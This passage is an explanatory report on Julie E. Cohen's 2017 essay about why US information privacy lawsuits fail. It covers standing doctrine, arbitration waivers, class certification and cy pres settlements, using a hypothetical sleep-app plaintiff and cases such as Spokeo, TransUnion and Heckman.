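# Julie E. Cohen's "Information Privacy Litigation as Bellwether for Institutional Change"

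## What does Cohen's essay argue, and about which lawsuits?

Information privacy litigation means lawsuits over the collection, use, disclosure or loss of personal data. In the United States, many of these suits follow a data breach, in which a thief copies records held by a company. In others, users object to what the company itself did with their data, such as tracking them across websites or selling their location. The law professor Eric Goldman saw similar issues in both kinds of suit. His paper *The Irony of Privacy Class Action Lawsuits* (Goldman 2012) covers only the United States, partly because US rules for class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims, are unusual by international standards.

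In *Information Privacy Litigation as Bellwether for Institutional Change* (2017), Julie E. Cohen, who holds a named chair in law and technology at Georgetown's law school, asks why information privacy lawsuits so rarely achieve anything and what their failure shows about courts. She wrote the essay for the DePaul Law Review's *Twenty-Second Annual Clifford Symposium on Tort Law and Social Policy*, which filled the journal's Winter 2017 issue. Tort law covers civil wrongs, such as negligence, and usually starts from an injury. Several other contributors examined the difficulties of privacy suits within existing legal doctrine. Catherine Sharkey asked whether data breach claims can survive the economic loss rule, which bars many negligence suits over purely financial loss, and Felix Wu wrote "How Privacy Distorted Standing Law".

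### One suit, from complaint to settlement

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a free app that records how people sleep, and two million people use it. The privacy policy promises to keep the logs private, but the company sells them to a data broker. A user named Ana reads about the sale in a newspaper. She has lost no money, and she doesn't know who holds her data now.

Suppose a statute forbids the sale and includes a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only the government, sue over a violation. It also provides statutory damages, a fixed $1,000 that the company owes for each violation without proof of financial loss. Ana's claim is then worth $1,000, less than a lawyer would spend before the first hearing. So her lawyers file a class action for all two million users. The claim is now worth $2 billion on paper, which makes it worth a lawyer's time and gives the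 company a strong reason to end it early.

The company's lawyers first challenge Ana's standing to sue. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges read this to mean that a person suing must have an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In Cooley's *Litigation Insights for Inside Counsel*, three of the law firm's attorneys explain that the injury must be concrete and particularized, and actual or imminent, not conjectural. Ana's difficulty is showing that her injury is concrete. A concrete injury may be intangible, but since the Supreme Court decided *Spokeo v. Robins* in 2016, a bare breach of a statute is not enough. If the judge thinks that the sale of the sleep logs did Ana no real harm, her federal case ends without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

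If Ana gets past this, the company invokes its terms of service, though it may well do so first. These include a boilerplate waiver, a standard contract term by which users give up legal rights. A common kind is an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court and often comes with a promise not to sue as part of a class. If the judge enforces the waiver, Ana has to take her $1,000 claim to an arbitrator alone, as does each of the other 1,999,999 users, and hardly any of them will bother.

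Without such a clause, Ana still needs class certification, the court's decision that the case may proceed as a class action. According to *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2025), a guide from the law firm Duane Morris, plaintiffs have to show that class treatment is the most appropriate way to decide the dispute. In suits for money, federal rules also require that the questions common to the class outweigh those that differ from person to person, so the company's lawyers look for differences, such as whether users ticked a consent box or installed the app before the box existed, and whether they logged every night for years or gave up after a week. If the judge finds that these differences matter more than what the users share, Ana can still pursue her own claim, but without the other two million claims she no longer has an economic reason to sue.

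Class actions that get this far usually settle. Suppose the company offers $8 million. The lawyers take a quarter and administration costs another $500,000, which leaves $5.5 million, or $2.75 for each of the two million users. Sending out that many payments would use up much of the money, so the two sides propose a cy pres settlement, which pays some or all of the money to third parties, usually charities or universities, instead of class members. (The name comes from an old trust-law phrase meaning "as near as possible".) If the judge approves the deal, Ana receives nothing and can never sue over the sale again.

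Real settlements have worked in a similar way. Google's settlement over Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, sent $500,000 to an ethics centre at Santa Clara University. Goldman, who teaches there, disclosed the payment in a footnote and said that the university's High Tech Law Institute had asked for a share of the money but did not get one.

### Many suits, few results

Cohen starts from the observation that information privacy lawsuits attract a lot of attention but have a "stunningly poor" track record. She writes in her abstract that new class complaints appear "seemingly every few weeks", that legal scholars compete to offer more comprehensive theories of the harm, and that large information businesses and their defence lawyers complain about the threat to profits and to "innovation", a word she puts in quotation marks.

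*Privacy as Pretense* (Muhawe and Bashir, 2023) later found that, of the data privacy cases US federal courts heard from 2000 to 2020, judges dismissed close to 60% for failing the injury requirement. That is a high rate for a single threshold test, and it fits Cohen's description. But suits can fail in other ways, so the remaining 40% or so were not necessarily wins. The rate also isn't evidence of why judges ruled as they did, which is the more ambitious part of Cohen's argument.

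Cohen identifies four "emerging conventions" for disposing of privacy claims: denial of standing, enforcement of boilerplate waivers, denial of class certification, and the cy pres settlement. These are the four points at which Ana's suit ran into trouble. Standing belongs to constitutional law, waivers to contract law, and class certification to civil procedure, while cy pres is borrowed from the law of charitable trusts. Any of them can end a suit without a court deciding whether the company wronged anyone. In a cy pres settlement, the company pays someone other than the class members, and in return it is released from two million claims.

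### Playing for rules

Cohen argues that the failure of most claims reflects the influence of powerful repeat players who want to minimise their exposure to claims of informational injury. This influence, in her view, explains why the four practices all protect the defendant despite their different origins.

The term comes from "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead," a 1974 article by the law and society scholar Marc Galanter. Galanter sorted litigants by how often they go to court. A "one-shotter," such as a person hurt in a car crash or a spouse in a divorce, may go to court once in a lifetime. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, fights similar cases all year, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the money to pursue its long-term interests. Some of its advantages are mundane: its lawyers know the court staff, it spreads the cost of expertise over many cases, and it often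 drafted the contract in dispute.

The repeat player's most important advantage here is its influence over legal rules. A one-shotter wants to win, or at least get paid, while a repeat player can care more about how a ruling will affect later cases. It therefore settles cases that might set a bad precedent and spends heavily on those that might set a good one. Over the years, precedent comes to favor the repeat player, and this can happen even if every judge is fair.

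Suppose the sleep app company faces twenty suits like Ana's and expects each to cost $8 million to settle. Ana is a sympathetic plaintiff because her employer bought the logs and passed her over for promotion, so the company pays $2 million more than that to settle her case. It then spends $1 million appealing another suit, in which the plaintiff cannot point to any consequence. If it wins a ruling that the sale of sleep logs is not a concrete injury, the other eighteen suits fail and it saves $144 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of that ruling is worth $14.4 million, against an outlay of $3 million. Ana cannot make this kind of bet because she has only one case.

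Galanter thought that one-shotters could improve their position by organising into groups that can pursue long-term goals. A class action gives Ana a limited version of this by pooling claims and providing experienced lawyers. On this view, a class-action waiver or a refusal to certify the class harms her more than losing a single motion would, because it removes the device that brought her closer to matching the company.

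### Stress and opportunity

Cohen calls the privacy lawsuit a marker of both institutional "stress" and institutional "opportunity", and she attributes the stress partly to rich defendants and partly to the kind of harm that courts now face. She describes this harm as predominantly "informational and infrastructural", meaning that it works through data and the networked systems that people depend on. Ana's case is a mild example. In a worse one, the broker turns the sleep logs into a health score, an insurer buys the score, and Ana pays slightly more for her policy for twenty years without learning why. Court procedure is much better suited to a car crash, which has a time, a place, and a victim who knows that it happened.

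These failures are also an opportunity because they show where procedure would have to change. The "bellwether" in Cohen's title is a familiar term to tort lawyers. When thousands of people sue over the same drug or medical device, a judge may try a few "bellwether" cases first to learn how the rest are likely to go. On that reading, privacy suits are the early cases, with many other claims about data-driven harm to follow. In the essay's abstract, Cohen asks how to adapt judicial process but doesn't settle the question there. Later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, she called the debate over the usual options, private versus public enforcement litigation, "an unproductive distraction" from the work of designing better public enforcement.

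Cohen makes two separate claims, one about the influence of repeat players and one about how well court procedure fits privacy harms. Even without repeat players, a procedure suited to car crashes would be a poor fit for a harm like Ana's insurance premium. Wealthy defendants would still litigate to shape the rules in their favor if the procedure fitted perfectly. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

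### The essay and the 2019 book

Two years after the essay, Cohen published a book on a much wider subject, the legal foundations of what she calls informational capitalism. Kapczynski's 2020 review, *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, contrasts the term with Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff concentrates on firms that watch people and steer their behaviour, while Cohen's term covers the whole economy that runs on information, including the power of platforms over markets and of employers over workers. On Kapczynski's reading, law helps build this power at every step. For example, it has let companies treat data and algorithms much like property, although neither is formally property.

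In the introduction to Part II of *Between Truth and Power*, which is about institutions, Cohen (2019) cites Galanter and applies his theory to today's repeat players: platform firms, data brokers, financial firms and owners of large intellectual property portfolios. She writes that such parties can "choose their battles and determine how they will be fought". She also argues that influence extends beyond courtroom tactics, because existing entitlements incline judges and regulators towards particular views of which business conduct calls for a response. She takes a historical parallel from Morton Horwitz's work on the nineteenth century, when American judges came to see the common law as a tool for promoting commerce.

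Cohen describes two further pressures. The first is that courts inherited their procedure from the industrial era, along with assumptions about what they may do, such as the presumption that they cannot investigate complaints or give advisory opinions. A judge cannot go and look at what the broker did with the sleep logs; someone with an injury has to bring a case. The second is managerialism, an ideology that Cohen ties to bringing market methods into government. She says it often, though not always, underlies beliefs about how to use new technology to manage legal processes. A reform that looks neutral and efficient can therefore favour one side.

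Chapter 5 of the book, "The End(s) of Judicial Process", covers courts and probably draws partly on the privacy essay, since their subjects overlap. Cohen did carry earlier work into the book; chapter 6, for example, has the same title as her 2016 article *The Regulatory State in the Information Age*. But chapter 5 and the essay have different titles, so it is safer to cite the essay for the four conventions and the book for managerialism and industrial-era procedure.

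### What would count against the thesis

The most obvious problem for Cohen's argument would be a run of successful cases in which judges recognised injuries like Ana's and certified classes, and the money reached the people affected. The problem would be greater if the losing defendants were large platforms rather than a dental clinic with one stolen laptop. In *Certifying Privacy Class Actions*, Cofone describes a surging number of lawsuits and expects them to become a key means of holding companies to account. But more filings alone would not weaken Cohen's argument, since she starts from the fact that there are many. Bigger settlements would not weaken it much either if the money went to lawyers and charities.

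A better explanation of why the lawsuits fail would weaken Cohen's argument just as much. Many of the claims may be weak. Damages of $1,000 for each of two million people would total $2 billion, and the prospect of such sums may lead lawyers to file suits in which nobody was harmed. Or the cause may lie outside the data industry. Judges developed much of standing doctrine in suits against the government, over matters such as environmental rules and surveillance, while worrying about their own role relative to Congress and the president. In that case, data companies would be using a defence that they did little to create. Plaintiffs' law firms also complicate the argument, because they can be repeat players too. A firm that brings privacy class actions year after year has its own long-run interests, and lawyers on both sides sign a cy pres settlement.

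Which cases companies settle and which they appeal would be better evidence for deciding between these explanations than how often large and small defendants win. If Cohen is right, companies should be settling with the most sympathetic plaintiffs, appealing against the least sympathetic, and paying for briefs in one another's appeals. Comparing win rates would not decide the question, because a precedent that a platform wins also protects the dental clinic.

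## Why do federal courts dismiss privacy suits for lack of injury?

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an "injury in fact", a link between that injury and the defendant rather than the independent act of someone else, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy the injury. Wu (2017), in *How Privacy Distorted Standing Law*, takes this test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a 1992 Supreme Court case about endangered species. Ana passes most of it easily, since the company sold her own sleep logs and a court could order it to pay her. She must still show that her injury is "concrete", a requirement to which the Supreme Court gave little separate attention before 2016.

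Three Supreme Court decisions largely shape how judges now interpret the injury requirement in privacy suits. Cohen's essay followed *Clapper* and *Spokeo* but preceded *TransUnion*, the decision that hurt class actions the most, by four years.

### Clapper and Spokeo

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people abroad challenged section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises surveillance of foreigners outside the country. They suspected that the government was intercepting their calls and emails, but they couldn't prove it because the government keeps its targets secret. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, found their claim "highly speculative" because they would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, relied on section 702 rather than another power, got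 approval from the surveillance court, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications, and caught a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. The majority required a future injury to be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs had also paid for precautions such as flying abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that they couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a danger they couldn't prove.

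Nobody in *Clapper* suggested that interception would be too trivial to count as an injury. In a data breach, the equivalent of interception has already happened, because a thief has the records. Companies cited *Clapper* anyway, arguing that identity theft was only a possibility. Muhawe and Bashir's *Privacy as Pretense* summarises research by Thomas Haley, who found that courts relied heavily on *Clapper* in data protection suits although it has little bearing on them.

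*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that sells profiles of people. Thomas Robins argued that errors in his profile hurt his job prospects by making him look overqualified and tied down by a family. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires firms that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and allows $100 to $1,000 in statutory damages for a wilful violation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit proceed because the information was about Robins himself. The Supreme Court vacated that decision. Justice Alito wrote that an injury must be "concrete" as well as "particularized", and that the Ninth Circuit had examined only whether the harm was personal. A risk of real harm could be enough, but a bare procedural violation was not. Publishing a wrong zip code, for example, would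 be unlikely to hurt anyone.

The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had a concrete injury, although Muhawe and Bashir write as if it had decided against him. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled that he did have one.

### TransUnion, person by person

In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report warned that he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, put this warning on the reports of people whose names matched a name on the list. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of a class of 8,185 people. According to Solove and Citron's *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), the jury found that TransUnion failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and broke two rules about disclosing files to consumers. The jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages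 and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. A divided Ninth Circuit panel then held that all 8,185 class members had standing on every claim, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021).

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, had standing because TransUnion had sent their reports to outside businesses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a 5–4 majority, compared their injury to defamation, in which someone tells others a damaging falsehood. The other 6,332 had the same kind of warning in their files but lacked standing because they could not show that TransUnion had sent it to any business. Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, which harms nobody because nobody else reads it.

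The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. The majority replied that a risk of harm might justify an order to stop, but not damages if the harm never happened. The answer might have differed if the risk itself had caused distress, but the class had offered no evidence of that. TransUnion had also told consumers about the warning in a separate letter that left out the summary of rights required by the disclosure rules. Only Ramirez could sue over this, because his lawyers had not shown that anyone else in the class had opened the letters. Foley's *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete* quotes the sentence that sums up the majority's reasoning: "An injury in law is not an injury in fact."

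At the jury's rate of $7,337.30 a person, the 6,332 accounted for about $46.5 million of the award. (The claims of the remaining 1,853 were not simply worth the other $13.6 million, since the jury's figure also covered the faulty letters.)

Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent, and the three liberal justices joined it. He argued that at the founding a person could sue over the violation of a private right without proving damage. The First Congress, for example, let copyright holders collect statutory damages even if they could not show monetary loss. He also thought it was common sense that a letter identifying someone as a potential terrorist is harmful.

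Ana is better placed than the 6,332 because her data did leave the company, but her lawyers still have to name an old legal wrong that hers resembles. Breach of confidence is probably a closer match than public disclosure of private facts, because the latter traditionally required publicity and the company told only one broker. Judges could disagree about whether the comparison holds, without having to consider whether the sale broke the statute.

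### The right plaintiff or the right harm?

Cohen includes denial of standing among the conventions she traces to repeat players. In 2021 she wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that "sustained assaults on standing to sue" and on class actions had drastically narrowed what privacy litigation could achieve. But she did not think a looser standing test would be enough, because a private suit starts from individual injury even when lawyers combine thousands of claims, while networked data processing causes harms spread across a population.

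Wu, writing for the same symposium, argued that courts once asked whether the person suing was the right plaintiff, but in privacy cases they began to ask whether the harm was of the right kind. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* wanted to see endangered animals on future trips. The Court readily accepted that losing this chance would be an injury, even though the harm is purely psychological and cancelling a trip might even leave a person financially better off. The plaintiffs lost because they had no actual travel plans, only "some day" intentions. Similarly, in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), everyone agreed that a police chokehold is an injury. Adolph Lyons lost his bid for an order against future chokeholds because he couldn't show that the police were likely to use one on him again.

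Wu finds the change in lower-court cases such as *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), in which a hacker had broken into a company's systems and potentially gained access to social security numbers and bank details. The Third Circuit described a chain of speculation much like the one in *Clapper*, but it started with someone acquiring the data, which was the last step in *Clapper*'s chain. The judges assumed that acquisition was not an injury. A California judge remarked that standing might not be Mount Everest in general, but was at least Kilimanjaro in his district's privacy cases. In a 2013 suit over Google's decision to combine personal data from its different products, the same judge required a plaintiff to show that he had "lost dollars of his own".

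According to Wu, the Supreme Court made this change official in *Spokeo* while claiming to change nothing. The Court cited four precedents for treating concreteness as a separate requirement, but Wu found no separate analysis of concreteness in any of them. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits soon applied the new test to suits against cable companies that had illegally kept customers' data. Both denied standing, but suggested that the result might have been different if the companies had disclosed or used the data. In a 2017 case, by contrast, the Third Circuit found standing, holding that improper disclosure could be a concrete injury even without any sign of misuse.

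If Wu is right, data companies inherited only part of their defence from suits against the government, and an important part developed in suits against companies. This partly supports Cohen, but Wu doesn't attribute the change to litigation strategy. He suggests that judges saw standing as a convenient way to dismiss suits in which nobody seemed to have been "really" harmed, and that privacy has long had a public relations problem.

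Wu also concedes that a looser test might not change many results. Employees who sued Starbucks over a data breach established standing in the Ninth Circuit in 2010 but lost on the merits in a separate ruling by the same court. Wu still thinks it matters whether a suit fails on standing or on the merits, because legislatures and state courts can change the law behind a ruling on the merits but not the Supreme Court's reading of Article III. So a company that litigates for favourable rules, as Galanter describes, should value a win on standing more than a win on the merits.

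### The case for requiring an injury

Defenders of the doctrine base their argument on the separation of powers, under which courts decide disputes between people with something at stake and elected branches settle general policy. The *TransUnion* majority warned that without a requirement of concrete harm, Congress could let virtually anyone sue over a violation of virtually any federal law. Private plaintiffs would then enforce the law for the public without being accountable to voters for how aggressively they do it.

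Some also object on practical grounds to class actions that pay people who have suffered nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022) complained that some courts had "circumvented" *Spokeo* by accepting standards that did not require real-world harm. The Chamber represents business, so its position is predictable, but the problem is real. Ten Eyck's *Dangerous Digital Standing* (2025) describes a suit against the clothing retailer American Eagle Outfitters by a "tester", a person who looks for violations in order to sue. The proposed class covered everyone in California whose messages through the website's chat feature the company had recorded, stored or shared without prior consent. It included people who didn't know about the recording and had shared nothing sensitive. Ana's class has the same weakness, since some of the two million users presumably wouldn't care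 who has their sleep logs.

The constitutional argument is least persuasive in suits like Ana's, because she is suing a company over her own records rather than asking a court to supervise the government or vindicate the public's general interest in obedience to law. Thomas wrote in *Spokeo* that the concern is generally absent when a private plaintiff enforces only personal rights against another private party. The doctrine also has critics outside the privacy field. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, published an article objecting that the doctrine has altered the balance of power between courts and Congress.

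The practical objection seems stronger, but it doesn't obviously call for a constitutional rule. If awards to unharmed people are too large, Congress can cap them, as it has for class actions under the Truth in Lending Act. Wu thinks judges should leave it to Congress to weigh the risk of a flood of trivial suits.

### Which privacy harms should count?

Solove and Citron reject the current injury requirement, but they also argue that the *TransUnion* majority misapplied it. Someone with a false terrorist warning on file may sensibly put off applying for a loan or a job until the agency removes it. The harm is the application that person never made, so they have no refusal letter to show a judge. Solove and Citron call this a data quality harm and add that a reasonable person would be distressed to learn of the warning.

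Solove and Citron also criticize the comparison with traditional wrongs. The majority cited intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs, as a traditional basis for a lawsuit. That tort doesn't require disclosure, so they ask why the 6,332 class members needed to show it. The tort isn't very old either. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in an 1890 law review article, and courts took decades to develop the torts that followed. A strict test of tradition would have prevented courts from recognizing those torts too.

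They go further for statutes in which Congress has created a private right of action. Regulators have too few staff to pursue every violation, so Congress offers statutory damages to reward people who enforce the law themselves. In a longer article, *Privacy Harms*, they argue that courts should not require proof of harm when a suit serves mainly to deter violations. The credit reporting statute also gave consumers the right to sue in exchange for severely limiting their privacy and defamation claims under state law. After *TransUnion*, many consumers can no longer sue in federal court but are still bound by those limits.

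The deterrence argument is more useful to someone like Ana than the argument for expanding the list of harms. Expanding the list would get more individuals into court, but whether a false record stopped someone from applying for a mortgage depends on that person's plans, so proving it for 6,332 people would take close to 6,332 small trials.

### Two attempts to measure the effect

For *Privacy as Pretense*, Muhawe and Bashir searched federal court records from 2000 to 2020, found 3,155 opinions, and read the filings to narrow these to 1,753 cases about personal data. Defendants challenged standing in 80% of them. Courts dismissed 57.55% of the challenged cases, often quoted as almost 60%, which is about 46% of all the cases. Even 46% may be too high for privacy suits in general, because the search found only documents containing the word "standing".

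In the district courts, the share of rulings against standing rose from 54.71% before *Spokeo* to 62.50% after it. The difference is statistically significant, but this comparison can't separate a change in the law from a change in the suits people file. The data also stop before *TransUnion*.

Muhawe and Bashir found that judges denied standing in 32.79% of challenges under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls and similar marketing, compared with 62.90% in other cases. One Texas court accepted distress, distraction and reduced battery life as injuries from unwanted calls. But in a 2006 suit against the data broker Acxiom, an Arkansas court held that unsolicited advertising by mail and a greater risk of identity theft were not enough for standing.

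This is hard to explain by repeat players alone, because banks and other frequent litigants are also defendants in robocall suits, where their standing challenges fail far more often. It fits better with Cohen's other claim, that courts struggle with harms that work through data, because any judge can recognise a ringing phone as a nuisance. Muhawe and Bashir do say that the imbalance between repeat players and occasional litigants plays a great role, but none of their results compares defendants by how often they are in court.

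In *Injury in Fact*, Cooper, Kobayashi and Romanosky (2026) tried to isolate the effect of *Spokeo*. They used what they call a "straddle design" to compare two samples of filings from Ninth Circuit cases, one exposed to the decision and one control. Such designs typically rely on suits filed before a ruling, some of them decided only afterwards, so the plaintiffs could not have chosen their cases with the ruling in mind.

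The researchers found that *Spokeo* had large effects on what the parties did. Defendants were selective about where they filed motions, and some cases settled early, so the cases that judges dismissed were not a random sample. The researchers estimated that *Spokeo* made the outcome worse for the plaintiff in 25% of the cases dismissed under it, which suggests that most of the others would have ended no better without it. The evidence that *Spokeo* changed the legal standard was mixed. Its impact was limited to class actions, and any change in how judges ruled was concentrated in robocall cases. This is consistent with Muhawe and Bashir's figures, because claims that usually survived had more room for their survival rate to drop.

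The results of Cooper and colleagues give Cohen's argument mixed support. If *Spokeo* barely changed the standard, it was a smaller victory for data companies than its critics believed. But selective motions and early settlements are what Galanter would expect from defendants who litigate to shape future rules, and it makes sense that they would concentrate on class actions, where more money is at stake. Any well-advised defendant might do the same, however. To support Cohen's claim specifically, the study would need to show that frequent defendants behave differently from occasional ones. It also covers only one circuit and does not address *TransUnion*, whose rule on unsent reports was much clearer.

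### Online tracking and data breaches since 2025

*TransUnion* has clearly affected suits over website tracking. Ashley Popa visited a pet supply store's website that used Clarity, a Microsoft product that records visitors' interactions so that the business can replay them. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and for intrusion upon seclusion, alleging that Clarity tracked more than 30 categories of data. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that she had no concrete injury because her claim was not close enough to the old privacy torts of intrusion upon seclusion or public disclosure of private facts.

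Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit* quotes the central passage, in which the judges wrote that Popa had identified "no embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" that Clarity collected, and nothing like the "highly offensive" conduct that the torts require. They thought the monitoring most resembled a store clerk watching shoppers. The case closely matches the change Wu described, since Popa's suit failed because the judges did not think being recorded in this way was the right kind of harm, not because the software might have recorded someone else. A clerk doesn't usually keep a replayable record of every customer, though, and one could argue that Pennsylvania's legislature had already decided whether that difference matters.

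The Third Circuit ruled for the video game retailer GameStop on similar grounds that same month, in another case about Clarity. But MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'* reports that two months earlier a different Ninth Circuit panel had revived a suit against Bloomingdale's over comparable software. The outcome may depend largely on what the plaintiff typed, because a suit about a pharmacy or therapy site would be easier to compare with the old torts than one about dog food.

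Data breach victims are more likely to establish standing if a thief has already published or used their data. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit found standing for a former employee whose records a ransomware gang had posted on the dark web, and distinguished its own earlier decision in *Reilly*. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit similarly let plaintiffs seek damages if they alleged that their stolen driver's licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not if they only feared future misuse. This is a little perverse, because a victim's right to sue depends on what the thief did with the data and not on how carelessly the company stored it.

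By August 2026 a federal district court in California had used *Popa* to deny class certification. Mayer Brown (2026) described the ruling as one of the first to apply *Popa* to standing at the certification stage. Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs standing to recover damages (Inside Class Actions, *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing*, 2021). If standing also depends on whether the software captured something embarrassing, a company can argue that the case cannot proceed as a class action because the court would have to examine what each visitor did on the site.

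## How do waivers, class-action rules and settlements limit privacy suits?

Even a user with a concrete injury may have waived the right to sue in court by accepting a company's terms of service. The enforcement of these boilerplate waivers is the second of Cohen's four conventions. A waiver stops a suit only if a judge upholds it, and until 2011 judges in some states often refused to do so.

### Terms of service and *Concepcion*

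Ana accepted her sleep app's terms when she tapped a button to open an account. Courts generally hold people to such terms if the screen gave reasonable notice of them, even if they didn't read them. The law firm Orrick (2023) notes that plaintiffs in privacy and data breach suits often accuse the company of breaking the same agreement that contains the waiver. Ana's best evidence is the company's promise to keep her logs private, but if that promise is binding, she is probably bound by the arbitration clause in the same agreement.

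The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as unconscionability, a state-law doctrine against grossly unfair terms. In *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Supreme Court applied that doctrine against class-action waivers in standard-form contracts when a company had allegedly cheated many customers out of small sums. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that courts, particularly in California, were refusing to enforce arbitration clauses despite the wording of the federal act.

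In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule against many class-action waivers in consumer contracts. Vincent and Liza Concepcion had sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T advertised as free. The Court reasoned that class-wide arbitration would sacrifice the speed and informality that arbitration is meant to provide. AT&T's clause was unusually generous. It promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last written offer, and the majority thought the Concepcions were better off under it than in a class action. But the ruling also protected companies with much less generous clauses.

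*Mass arbitration* (Glover, 2022) describes the spread of these clauses as part of a 40-year campaign to eliminate class actions, and names defence lawyers and the US Chamber of Commerce among those attacking them. This is good evidence for Cohen's claim about repeat players, although the campaign came from business in general rather than data companies in particular. *Concepcion* was about sales tax, but data companies could use the ruling by adding a paragraph to their terms.

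A waiver can also bar class actions without mentioning arbitration. After a data breach at Marriott, a trial judge certified classes of hotel guests and left the company's class-waiver defence for later. The Fourth Circuit held in 2023 that the judge had to rule on the waiver before certifying the classes, according to Privacy Security Academy's *Advanced Data Privacy Cybersecurity Breach* (2024). The order matters because the pressure on a company to settle usually comes from certification.

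### Mass arbitration

Plaintiffs' lawyers eventually found a weakness in the arbitration clauses. Companies commonly agree to pay most of the arbitration fees, partly so that judges won't find the clause unfair, and they owe those fees separately for each case. Suppose Ana's lawyers advertise online, sign up 20,000 of the two million users and file all their claims at once. At $2,000 in fees per claim, the company would owe $40 million before an arbitrator had considered any of them. That is five times what it offered the entire class, so the company might now prefer a class action, which its own terms forbid.

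Business groups call this an abuse. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Enforce Arbitration Agreements* repeats a company's complaint that law firms have "exerted massive settlement pressure" by filing thousands of nearly identical claims. That complaint has some merit, since the fees are the same whether the claims are good or worthless. The complaint that there are too many individual claims deserves less sympathy, because the companies insisted on individual claims. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions*, companies have responded by requiring test cases to finish before the rest can start, adding terms that shift fees to people who bring frivolous claims, and sometimes refusing to pay.

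Ticketmaster went further, as the Ninth Circuit described in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* (2024). The case concerned ticket prices, not privacy, but any app could use the same terms. In 2021 Ticketmaster and its corporate partner Live Nation were trying to force an earlier group of customers into individual arbitration, and they expected a large number of claims if they succeeded. They became the first subscriber to New Era ADR, an arbitration company founded the year before to protect clients from "mass arbitration risk", and later that day New Era published its rules for mass claims. Eleven days afterwards, Ticketmaster changed its terms so that anyone who used its website accepted those rules, even for tickets they had already bought. Customers could hardly avoid accepting, because they had to return to the site to use their digital tickets.

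New Era's rules put similar claims into a batch and sent three of them to an arbitrator first. The arbitrator's decisions on common issues then bound everyone else in the batch, and anyone who joined later. The three hearings were confidential, so a customer could lose because of a hearing she had no chance to attend and whose record she couldn't see, while the company had taken part in all three. Customers had no right to discovery (getting documents from the other side) and had to fit their complaints into ten pages. The company could appeal an order to change its conduct, but a customer couldn't appeal a refusal to issue one.

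The judges called the rules "internally inconsistent, poorly drafted, and riddled with typos" and held that the whole agreement was unconscionable. As a second ground, the majority held that the Federal Arbitration Act did not displace California's *Discover Bank* rule in this case. The third judge reached the same result because, he wrote, *Concepcion* concerned traditional arbitration between two parties and the federal act didn't cover this kind of mass procedure. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025) reported.

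*Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), a post by defence lawyers on Class Defense Blog, argues that the decision was flawed but narrow, since it depended on New Era's peculiar rules. The post is probably right that a company with better drafting and a more established arbitration provider would have done better. Ana's company, with an ordinary clause, could still rely on *Concepcion*.

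*Heckman* comes closer to direct evidence of Cohen's repeat players than any of the dismissal statistics. A large company anticipated a category of claims and changed the rules for them while a related case was still under way. Nobody disputed that its lawyers and the arbitration provider showed a "remarkable degree of coordination" in devising the procedures. But the company lost, and the opposing lawyers' firm, known for mass arbitration, is also a repeat player.

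### What two million people have in common

Some plaintiffs never agreed to a waiver. Ana, for example, has no contract with the broker that bought her logs. If she sued the broker, no waiver would block her, but the court could still deny class certification, which is Cohen's third convention.

Federal Rule 23 requires a class to share at least one question of law or fact whose answer matters to every claim. Ana's class easily meets this requirement, called commonality, because every member's claim depends on whether the company sold the logs and whether the statute forbids the sale. It will have more trouble showing predominance, which requires such common questions to outweigh individual ones, like who consented and what happened to each user afterwards.

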